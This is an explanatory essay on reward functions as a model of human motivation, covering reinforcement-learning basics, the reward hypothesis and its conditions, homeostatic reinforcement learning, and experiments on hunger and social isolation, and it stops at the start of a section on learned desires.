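# Reward functions as a model of human motivation, and what differences between people imply for value learning

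## What a reward function is and how it is applied to people

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or outcome. An agent with a reward function learns to act in ways that maximize the total over time. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn by trial and error. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists have used it to describe people. In their account, a person learns and acts to gain reward from food, warmth, company and other goods, and people differ partly because they weight these goods differently.

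This description matters in practice to artificial intelligence researchers who work on value learning, which means having a machine learn what people value instead of writing its objective by hand. Value learning requires some model of human values, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that several of the main methods assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

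### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, lists the standard parts. At each moment, the agent is in a state, s, such as standing hungry in the kitchen, and takes an action, a, such as opening the fridge. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. The reward function R(s) gives each state a number, high for good states and low or negative for bad ones.

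What counts is the total over time, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it lies one step ahead and as 8.1 when it lies two steps ahead. The value of a state, under a given policy, is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

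The agent has to estimate this quantity from experience, and its learned estimate is its value function. One common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate by means of the next one. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, explains it with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday at 60%. The forecaster need not wait until Saturday to learn something, because Tuesday's figure is already a reason to lower Monday's. For rewards, the correction is

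δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

that is, the reward in the old state, plus the discounted estimate for the new state s′, minus the old estimate. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected and the agent raises V(s).

### Reward, value, utility and pleasure

These words are easy to confuse, but an example from Haas shows how most of them differ. Grinding coffee beans is almost certainly not worthwhile in itself, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which may be worthwhile in itself.

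Suppose a woman with a heavy cold makes her morning coffee. Her reward function assigns a positive number to the taste of coffee, whether or not she has a cold. Her value function assigns a high number to grinding the beans, so she grinds them. The reward signal is the feedback her nervous system generates at the first sip, and today it is weak because she can hardly taste anything. After a few weeks of weak signals, her estimate for grinding would fall. Her preference is a comparison that ranks coffee above tea. An economist who has watched her choose coffee every day can record that preference in a utility function, with coffee at 2 and tea at 1, without explaining how she came to have it.

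In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin treats the relation between reward and pleasure (the felt enjoyment of the sip) as uncertain. Pleasure might be the reward itself, a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among others.

The word "value" is also ambiguous. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment it often means a moral principle. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert finds that researchers use both senses in papers on training language models from human feedback, without always distinguishing them.

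### Weights and features: Ana and Ben

To describe people who want different things, one needs a form in which their reward functions can differ. The simplest is linear. List the features of an outcome that people care about, score the outcome on each feature, and give each person a weight for each. The reward is the sum of weight times feature:

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x)

Let the features be food, warmth and company, in that order. Ana's weights are (3, 1, 1) and Ben's are (1, 1, 3). Each can have a good meal alone for the evening, which scores (2, 1, 0), or a modest supper with friends, which scores (1, 1, 2).

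| | Good meal alone | Modest supper with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Ben | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 |

Ana eats alone and Ben joins the friends, although they agree on every fact about the two evenings. Both evenings score the same on warmth, so it doesn't affect the choice. The evening with friends offers one unit less food and two units more company than the evening alone, so anyone who weights food more than twice as heavily as company will eat alone.

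The numbers carry less information than they seem to. If all of Ana's weights were multiplied by ten, she would get 70 against 60 and still stay in. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains this using the distinction between syntax and semantics in linguistics. A reward of 7 is syntax, and it has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. Ben's 8 is therefore no evidence that he gets more out of his evening than Ana gets out of her 7.

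The reward for one evening also does not settle what Ana should do. Suppose the friends plan a feast for tomorrow, scoring (2, 1, 3), and will invite whoever comes tonight. The feast has a reward of 10 for Ana. With a discount factor of 0.9, going out tonight has a value of 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15, while eating a good meal alone on both nights has a value of 7 + 0.9 × 7 = 13.3. Ana now goes out, even though her reward function is the same, because going out has different consequences.

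The linear form is convenient but restrictive. It cannot represent food tasting better in company unless we add "food in company" as a fourth feature. It also gives Ana the same weight on food when she is starving as when she has just had lunch. Models of bodily need are meant to fix this second problem.

### The two roles of a reward function

A machine's reward function defines optimal behaviour, since the best policy is the one that collects the most reward. It also describes the feedback from which the agent learns. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between reward that defines the task and reward that leaves "bread crumbs" for the learner. A chess program that gets a point only for winning has a clear task but very little feedback to learn from. Giving it points for captured pieces would speed up its learning, but might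 also teach it to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

Nobody designed a reward function for Ana, so one thing need not play both roles in her. Butlin uses the feedback role to define a human reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as having value for the purposes of learning. People have such a disposition toward food, but not toward a friendship with a particular person, which they have to learn to value.

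Does this innate function also define what would be best for Ana, or what she is trying to achieve? In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this the puzzle of reward. A learning signal has to be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce, but a target has to be something a person could pursue for its own sake, such as a mathematical proof or the happiness of their children. If the signal were the target, the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced it, and people regard such behaviour as pathological.

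De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence. The mind uses signals on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, and that estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx argues, reward signals are evidence about an underlying quantity, "basic value", and the mind pursues that quantity rather than the signals. An artificially produced signal is then like an optical illusion, which people can allow for once they know its source. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in regulating motivation, and it is not obvious how to measure it.

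One can accept that the roles are separate without accepting that solution. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* separates them more mechanically. It describes an agent that plans based on its desires, and a crude process that edits those desires whenever the reward differs from the prediction. The process edits the agent's desire for whatever it is thinking about at the time, such as sweets, a friend, or a stubbed toe. The agent ends up wanting sweets and friends. It may also come to want the reward signal if it was thinking about the signal at the right moment, but nothing in the process makes that the only thing it wants.

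### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Applied to people, this is a strong claim because it implies that a single number can represent everything a person cares about.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a set of preferences must be like for the claim to hold. They treat goals as preferences between histories, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

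- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is allowed, and having no view on the matter is not.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads, whatever the coin's bias.
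- Continuity: if someone ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some bias of the coin makes a toss between apple and chocolate exactly as good as a certain banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends on that event alone.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that preferences meeting them have a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. The reward for each event can then be defined as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on the agent's entire past. The fifth condition, on time, removes that dependence. Under it, the utility of an event t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the reward r(t) depends only on the latest experience.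 This is called a Markov reward, and it is the kind that standard algorithms use. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward function exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

Some preferences about sequences cannot be expressed by adding up a reward for each moment. Suppose a man wants coffee on one morning of the weekend and tea on the other, in either order, and the reward depends only on the day and the drink. Coffee then tea, and tea then coffee, must both score higher than coffee twice and tea twice. But the two varied weekends together contain the same four rewards as the two unvaried ones. Their combined totals are therefore equal, so the varied weekends cannot both score higher than the others. Abel and colleagues found the same problem with an either/or goal in an abstract environment with two states and two actions, and with the instruction to keep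 moving in one direction, whichever direction that is. They also tested random goals in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the goals had no matching reward function.

In the weekend example, a reward for variety is easy to write if Sunday's state includes a memory of what the man drank on Saturday. Adding memory to the state also works for any other preference that breaks only the condition on time, since a utility function can still represent it. However, the state may have to include much of the person's past.

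### Where human preferences break the conditions

A person can care about many things and still be described by a reward function. Ana cares about three goods, and her weights combine them into one number. A reward function is harder to apply when people will not or cannot say how much of one good makes up for another.

Completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, is one of the first to fail when reward functions are applied to people. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that are hard to compare. Happiness and justice may be such a pair, and so may a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which have no obvious common measure. A person who has to choose between the walk and the breakfast will pick one, but the choice does not show that they had ranked the two. A reward function has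 no way to record that a ranking is missing.

The same paper cites the Allais paradox as evidence against independence. In its usual version, people first choose between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance that is common to both options, which yields a million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore this common part. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money produces both choices.

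Continuity fails when someone would refuse a trade whatever they were offered in return. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) models the refusal as an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe one. Suppose that outcome is the death of Ana's child. Continuity requires some gamble between the good meal and the death to be exactly as good for Ana as the modest supper. No such gamble exists, because any risk of the death makes it worse than the supper, and with no risk it is just the good meal, which she prefers. One number cannot represent this preference, but two ranked numbers can, if Ana compares the risk first and considers the meal only when the risks are equal.

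It is doubtful that many people really have preferences like that. A parent who drives a child to a restaurant accepts a tiny risk of a fatal crash for the sake of dinner. The parent may still be sincere in refusing to put a price on the child's life, in which case the parent's words and actions point to different reward functions.

People's attitudes to time also fit the model badly. With a fixed discount factor between 0 and 1, it is never better to receive the smaller of two rewards first. At 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 followed by 2 is worth 2.8, while 2 followed by 1 is worth 2.9. Yet Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising sequences of payments, even when those sequences paid less in total. A reward function can accommodate this preference by treating improvement as a feature, which again means adding memory to the state. Slower changes in preferences are harder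 to accommodate, because standard methods assume a fixed reward function and human preferences, as Lambert notes, drift with experience.

Bowling and colleagues answer some of this by distinguishing having a goal from pursuing it well. On their view, the long record of human irrationality in psychologists' experiments does not show that human goals violate the conditions. That is a fair answer for plain mistakes, but it does not help with someone who sees the two Allais choices side by side, understands the argument for independence, and stands by both answers. That person's preference for certainty is part of their goal, and an ordinary reward function over sums of money misdescribes it. The model looks safest for everyday choices between familiar goods at modest stakes, such as where to have supper.

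### A summary of choices or a hypothesis about the brain

A reward function can fit someone's choices perfectly without corresponding to anything in their head. Haas contrasts neoclassical economists, who hold only that people choose as if they maximised an internal function, with neuroeconomists, who study choice by measuring the brain and hold that it actually assigns a subjective value to each option. In a typical experiment, neuroeconomists offer people choices, infer from the choices what each option is worth to them, and look for neural signals that match. They have found that a sum of money loses subjective value when it comes with a demanding task, which lets them measure mental effort in money.

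The two claims need different evidence. As a summary of Ana's behavior, the weights (3, 1, 1) are correct if they predict what she chooses. If she stays in because she is shy, and cares no more for food than Ben does, the weights can still be a correct summary, but they are wrong as a hypothesis about her brain. Shyness and a love of food would lead to different choices when circumstances change. If Ana is shy, she might gladly go out with her oldest friends, but if she cares most about food, her choice would still depend on the meal.

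The hypothesis about the brain is in dispute. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a lengthy debate over whether the brain explicitly represents the values of actions. Critics prefer models that adjust the policy directly, although Fox and Loewenstein argue that those models also involve value. Part of the disagreement is over what "reinforcement learning" means. According to *we need a field of reward function design*, the brain does not do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under that name. It is much easier to say that the brain does if the term covers anything that follows the old psychological law that rewarded actions become more frequent.

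A person may also have more than one reward function. Butlin notes that people seem to learn values through several systems, and if those systems use different reward functions, no single one is the person's reward function. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz doubts that knowing a person's reward function would be enough to identify their values. People may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes, and Aronowitz argues that either one alone gives an incomplete account of what a person values.

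Anyone who thinks the brain is driven by reward also has to explain where the reward comes from. A video game gives its player points, but nothing outside Ana gives her points for an apple or an embrace. The psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, whom Haas quotes, call this difficulty the paradox of reward. Ana tastes the apple and feels the warmth of the embrace, and her own body has to turn these sensations into rewards.

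## How bodily needs can generate rewards

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, explain the paradox of reward by comparing animals with machines. An engineer who trains a self-driving car decides how many points it gains for a quick journey and loses for breaking traffic laws. Nobody sets such points for an animal, and animals have no extra sense through which they could receive a score from the world.

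Evolution may have built in the reward function. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, since pathways run from the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that monitors the body, to neurons that respond to reward. But a fixed list of tastes and scores would not be enough, because inner rewards also depend on the state of the person who receives them. A hamburger is worth less to Ana after lunch than before it, and even less if she is also nervous about an exam.

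### Why evolution would supply proxies

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet animals find sugar and warmth rewarding instead of having reproduction itself as their goal. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, examines why by imagining evolution as a designer, while stressing that the real process has no aims. Such a designer could not give an organism instructions for every situation, because there are too many. It also could not give the organism the goal of reproduction and leave it to calculate how to act. To decide whether to eat a berry, an animal would have to estimate how each option changed its expected number of offspring, and no nervous system could do that for every choice.

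If an animal is rewarded for simpler things, such as sweetness and warmth, it doesn't have to calculate what will help it survive. It can detect these proxies at once, and in its ancestors' environment they usually accompanied survival.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed in a simulation that a proxy reward can serve an animal better than a reward tied directly to reproductive success. Their artificial agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, which stood in for reproductive success, rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues trained agents on each of 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every function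 that did better than the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, however, agents spent so much effort on water that they ate too little.

With unlimited time, a reward only for eating would have been enough, because the agent's learning rule finds the best policy for any reward function. Drinking would gain value because it makes eating possible. But the agent's life is limited, and the penalty for thirst saved it from having to discover this link, which was the same in every environment. It still had to learn where the water was, which differed from one life to the next. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards can help a limited agent achieve its designer's goals.

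### From need to reward

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by searching through thousands of candidates. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives rewards from homeostasis, the process that keeps a body's temperature, blood sugar and other internal variables within narrow bounds. The model has four parts.

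The internal state H lists the current levels of these variables, h₁, h₂ and so on. The set-point H* lists the levels that the body works to maintain. The drive D(H) measures how far the body is from its set-points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how deficits combine, and Keramati and Gutkin take n to be greater than m and m greater than 1. Finally, if an outcome changes the internal state by an amount K, its reward is the fall in drive that it causes:

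r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that takes the body further from its set-points has a negative reward, which is a punishment.

Suppose n is 3 and m is 2, and Ana comes home very hungry and slightly cold, with a food deficit of 4 and a warmth deficit of 1. Her drive is √(64 + 1) = 8.06. A unit of food lowers it to √(27 + 1) = 5.29, so the reward is 2.77. A unit of warmth lowers it only to √64 = 8, for a reward of 0.06. The rewards change with her deficits:

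| Deficits | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Food 4, warmth 1 | 2.77 | 0.06 |
| Food 1, warmth 4 | 0.06 | 2.77 |
| Food 4, warmth 4 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

In the linear reward function, Ana's weights were fixed. Here they depend on how hungry and cold she is. For a very small amount of food or warmth, the reward is roughly the amount multiplied by the slope of the drive, so the slope acts as the weight. With a food deficit of 4 and a warmth deficit of 1, the weights are 2.98 for food and 0.19 for warmth. Swapping the deficits swaps the weights, but the formula stays the same. If Ana had eaten before one of two evenings, someone who watched her on both might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

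The last row of the table shows how one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. Ana is as hungry as in the first row, but the same food earns a point less because she is also freezing. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with animal experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The effect depends on the exponents n and m. If both were 1, a unit of food would earn exactly 1 point however cold Ana was, as long as she had a food deficit.

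Rewards also shrink as a need is met. If Ana starts with deficits of 4 in food and 1 in warmth, four successive units of food earn her 2.77, 2.29, 1.59 and 0.41. A fifth would take her past her set-point and earn her −0.41. The shrinking rewards make her cautious, because one unit for certain earns 2.77, while an even chance of two units or none earns 2.53 on average. Variety also earns her more. If both deficits are 4, one unit each of food and warmth earns 3.97, while two units of food earn 2.83. Juechems and Summerfield cite early conditioning experiments that fit this pattern, in which animals valued a cue for both food and water more than an equivalent cue for only one of them.

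### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

An animal that learns from these rewards tries to maximise their discounted sum. Keramati and Gutkin proved that in doing so it also minimises its discounted deviation from the set-points. Let the drive begin at D₀ and then take the values D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. The sum of discounted rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, discounted by one more step, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

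D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The bracket on the right is the sum of discounted deviations. The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is less than 1, so it maximizes total reward by minimizing that sum.

The proof covers paths that end at the set-point. Real bodies never stay there, since they keep burning food and losing heat. But the result also holds for endless paths if the drive stays within some limit, because discounting shrinks the leftover term towards zero.

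Discounting is essential to the result. Consider three ways in which a body might get from a drive of 8 to a drive of 0 in two steps:

| Successive drives | Discounted deviation (γ = 0.9) | Total reward (γ = 0.9) | Total reward (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 | 2 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 0 | 6 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 8, 20, 0 | 20 | 6.0 | 8 |

Without discounting, all three paths give the same total reward, although the third might kill the animal. The reward for getting better exactly cancels the punishment for getting worse. With discounting, the animal prefers to recover early. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. But this argument depends on their defining reward as a change in drive. An animal punished at every moment in proportion to its current drive would avoid the third path without any discounting, so the proof does not show that every creature that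 regulates its body must discount the future.

The model also explains why an animal might disturb its own body on purpose. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue and then an alcohol injection every day. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

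A rat that warms up in response to the cue moves away from its set-point before anything has lowered its temperature. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could either warm up or do nothing when the cue appeared. Warming up led to a smaller overall deviation than doing nothing, which was followed by a large drop in temperature. Since larger deviations are larger punishments, the agent learned to warm up. The model predicts that animals can also learn deliberate anticipatory actions, such as pressing a lever for heat when a signal announces cold. A rival theory, allostasis, treats such anticipation as purely reflexive, so an experiment could distinguish between the two theories.

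### Hull's theory and the problem of taste

The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943, long before this model, that reward is the reduction of a need. His drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s, but it could not explain anticipation like that of the rats, or why people work for money, which satisfies no bodily need. Combining drive reduction with reinforcement learning explains both, because a value function passes reward back from food to whatever predicts food.

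A third objection was harder to answer. If reward is the reduction of a need, food should be rewarding however it enters the body, but animals do not find food injected into a vein rewarding. A 1969 experiment found something similar with water. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow one replaced it. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. These animals soon switched to it, then pecked more slowly as their thirst was satisfied. For the other group, it delivered the same amount of water through a tube into the stomach, and they never switched to it.

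Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell what a food will do for the body, and computes the reward from that estimate without waiting for digestion. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero, so it produces no reward, although it still relieves thirst. Saccharin tastes as though it contains energy, so animals pursue it even though it provides none. On this account, the reward relies on two proxies, taste for nutrition and nutrition for reproductive success.

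*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) tested this version of the model on rats' appetite for salt. Rats normally avoid strong salt water, but they drink it eagerly when they lack sodium. They drink lithium chloride just as eagerly, apparently because it tastes like salt, but show much less interest in potassium chloride. Duriez and colleagues tuned simulated rats to match the animals' weak preference for potassium. The simulated rats then reproduced a pattern in the animals' release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning. Dopamine responses to sodium rose with deprivation and fell as the animals became sated. The dopamine result is a real test of the model because the tuning did not use those data. The lithium result is weaker evidence because the model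 assumes from the start that inexperienced rats can't tell lithium from sodium.

The model can also generate behaviour over much longer periods. An animal whose only food has the wrong balance of nutrients must eat too much of one or too little of another, and species differ in how they compromise. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to walk around and find two kinds of food. They rewarded it for approaching its nutritional set-points, with small deductions for effort and poor posture. By changing only the animal's metabolism, they reproduced three compromises that biologists have observed in real animals. They also shifted its long-term diet by changing each nutrient's weight in the reward.

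### Does the model extend to company?

Ana and Ben differ most in how much they care about company, but the evidence so far concerns food, water, salt and heat. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and they list social rewards as a remaining challenge. If the need for company works like hunger, a period without company should create a deficit that makes company more rewarding.

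Tomova et al. (2020) ran the first experiment to compare brain responses to isolation and to fasting in the same people. Forty healthy adults with active social lives each spent ten hours alone, without social media, email or fiction. On another day they went ten hours without food, and on a third they did neither. After each session they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers.

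Thirty-six of the forty people were lonelier at the end of isolation than at the start. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their craving for company after isolation at 66 on average, compared with 80 for food after fasting, and the ratings for company varied more from person to person. People who craved food more after fasting also tended to crave company more after isolation, with a correlation of 0.64. This might mean that some people react more strongly to any unmet need, or only that some people give higher ratings.

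The brain results are less clear. Tomova's team focused on a small midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. When they defined the region by its anatomy, it responded more to food pictures after fasting than after isolation, but did not respond significantly more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting. The expected difference for social pictures appeared only when the team analyzed just the parts of each person's midbrain that reacted most to reward and novelty in a separate task.

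They also trained a program to tell food pictures from flower pictures by the pattern of midbrain activity after fasting, then tested it on social pictures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 54.2% of the time after isolation and 53.4% on the ordinary day, which was not a significant difference. Comparing the patterns directly gave better support for a similarity between the two cravings, because midbrain activity for social pictures after isolation looked more like activity for food pictures after fasting than like activity for food pictures on the ordinary day. Outside the midbrain, the two cravings mostly involved different areas. In the striatum, which receives many of the midbrain's signals, food craving appeared mainly in the nucleus accumbens and social craving in the caudate.

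The comparison with the ordinary day complicates the analogy further. Deprivation did not significantly raise the midbrain's response to whatever people had gone without. Instead, food pictures produced less activity after isolation than on the ordinary day, and there was a similar trend for social pictures after fasting. So part of the difference between isolation and fasting may come from hungry people losing interest in company. The homeostatic model predicts that one need should suppress another, as when Ana's cold made her food less rewarding. But it also predicts a stronger response to what is missing, and the evidence for that comes more from people's ratings than from their brain activity. The ordinary day was an imperfect baseline, though, because the researchers did not control what people ate or whom they met.

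Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues ran a similar comparison with thirty women and eight-hour sessions in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (2023). In standardised terms, fasting increased hunger almost twice as much as isolation increased loneliness. Both conditions reduced energy and increased fatigue similarly. On ordinary days the women had four meals or snacks and four half-hour calls with friends or family. Hunger stayed steady on those days but loneliness still rose, which suggests that a call relieves loneliness less than a meal relieves hunger. In a second study, of 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown, energy dropped on days without contact only among people who lived alone or described themselves as very sociable.

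In mice, a need for company looks more like an ordinary appetite. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* presents evidence that certain dopamine neurons help to detect or close the gap between the company an animal has and the company it wants. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* describes mice that sought more contact after a short isolation and then gradually lost interest, as if sated. But these mice also ate more while alone, whereas the homeostatic formula implies that an unmet need for company should make food less rewarding.

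Long isolation is the greatest difficulty for this account. A growing deficit should produce a growing drive, but in Tomova's experiment, people who had been lonely for a long time craved company less after the ten hours of isolation than other participants did, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, a review of human and animal research, finds a similar dampening in brain regions linked to motivation. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal studies, reports that isolation of any length up to a week has broadly similar effects, while the effects of chronic isolation appear after two weeks at the earliest and then get worse. Perhaps the set-point for company falls when people go without it. Causation could also run the other way. Lonely people in Tomova's study responded less to food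 pictures too, so a generally unresponsive reward system may have made them more likely to become lonely.

Nobody has measured a set-point for company in people. *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation*, a summary of the experiment by the US health agency NCCIH, says a vital next question is how much contact, and what kind, is enough to end the craving. Tomova's team measured craving through ratings and pictures but did not test how much effort or money people would spend to get company. The experiments support the idea that a lack of company can make people want it, but they do not yet show that this want follows the same equation as hunger.

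### Set-points for money and moral worth

Juechems and Summerfield extend the model beyond the body by proposing that people also acquire cognitive set-points, which are desired levels of things such as financial stability, moral worth or professional status. Progress towards such a level is rewarding in the same way as a meal. For example, a student can decide to become a lawyer without comparing every possible future, and that goal then makes studying rewarding because it brings her closer to becoming one.

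Money looks like a bad fit, since people who get richer often want still more. Juechems and Summerfield point to a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. A driver who wanted to earn as much as possible per hour of work would drive longest on the best days. But the drivers went back to work the next morning, so the study is better evidence for a daily earnings target than for a level of wealth that satisfies people.

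Brain imaging offers some support for the idea that the brain steers towards a level of wealth. In one experiment, people made a series of unrelated gambles in which their earlier winnings had no bearing on the best choice. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, still tracked how much they had accumulated. Steering towards a level of wealth requires some record of current wealth, and this activity could be that record. It could equally serve other purposes, such as setting a person's mood.

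In another experiment, by Juechems and others, people ran a virtual zoo and were paid according to their number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. They chose animals based partly on what was on offer and partly on what the zoo lacked. One area of the frontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance, and another tracked how large the imbalance was. The experiment shows that the brain can compute the kinds of quantities the theory requires. It is weak evidence that people naturally seek balance among their goals, because the participants were paid for balance. Juechems and Summerfield also note that both animals were eventually converted into money.

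They also cite birds that choose riskier food options at dusk, when they need enough energy to survive a cold night. These birds do seem to be aiming for a particular energy level. But the drive function above makes a hungry animal avoid gambles, so explaining the birds' behaviour requires an extra assumption, such as a sharp energy threshold below which a bird dies.

The proposal relies on analogy to explain moral worth. Ana may feel uneasy after letting a friend down and better after making amends. This resembles a deficit being corrected, but the same feelings could come from a learned dislike of upsetting people. Juechems and Summerfield also admit that they do not know how people come to have such goals, and that explaining goals by their rewards would be circular if rewards are defined by distance from goals.

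### Overeating, curiosity and wanting without liking

In the worked example, a fifth unit of food cost Ana 0.41, so she should have stopped at four. People often eat dessert when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If the fifth unit is a dessert with a bonus of 1, it earns 0.59 and Ana eats it. In the simulations, agents with access to such food settled above their set-points. The bonus describes overeating but doesn't explain why the body's signals of fullness fail to cancel the bonus. It also makes the set-point harder to identify. In a simple case with one need and a drive equal to the squared deficit, Keramati and Gutkin show that adding a bonus of T produces the same rewards as raising the set-point by T/2K, so someone who saw only what Ana ate could not tell whether she loved dessert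 or had a higher set-point for food.

Curiosity does not seem to start from a deficit. A kitten chases string when it is warm and fed, and people solve crosswords on the train. Keramati and Gutkin's theory does not cover rewards for novelty, but a second simulation by Singh and colleagues shows how such rewards might arise without a set-point. Their agents lived in a world with two boxes, which held no food for the first half of each life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box less unpleasant than other things a hungry agent could do. Agents with this function practised on empty boxes, so they could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Opening boxes had become rewarding because it was useful to agents in general, even though it met no need while the boxes were empty.

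It is also hard to separate desire from pleasure in the homeostatic model. Incentive salience theory, associated with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, distinguishes "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the pull it exerts. In Keramati and Gutkin's account of the theory, an animal learns the value of a food as it would be in a standard bodily state, and hunger then multiplies that value by a factor ψ. Hunger can therefore immediately increase a rat's desire for food, without any new learning. Juechems and Summerfield point out that the theory does not explain how the animal represents its internal state or chooses between appetites. The theory is also difficult to reconcile with the rats that warmed up before their injection, because their temperature was still normal when the cue appeared, so there was no bodily need that ψ could amplify.

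But it does describe cases that drive reduction handles badly. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people sometimes act on liking alone, as when they buy shoes on impulse or linger at a party after doing their social duty. Conversely, some drug users crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that addiction could arise if a set-point rose with use, leaving the user in deficit. That would explain the growing craving. But in their formula, a larger deficit also makes the same dose more rewarding, so if people feel reward as pleasure, the user should enjoy the drug more.

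## How innate rewards become learned desires

Ana was born liking sweet things, but she wasn't born wanting ice cream, her oldest friend's company or the proof of a theorem. Her genes could not have specified these things in advance, so some learning process must produce the desires from a few inborn rewards and her experiences.

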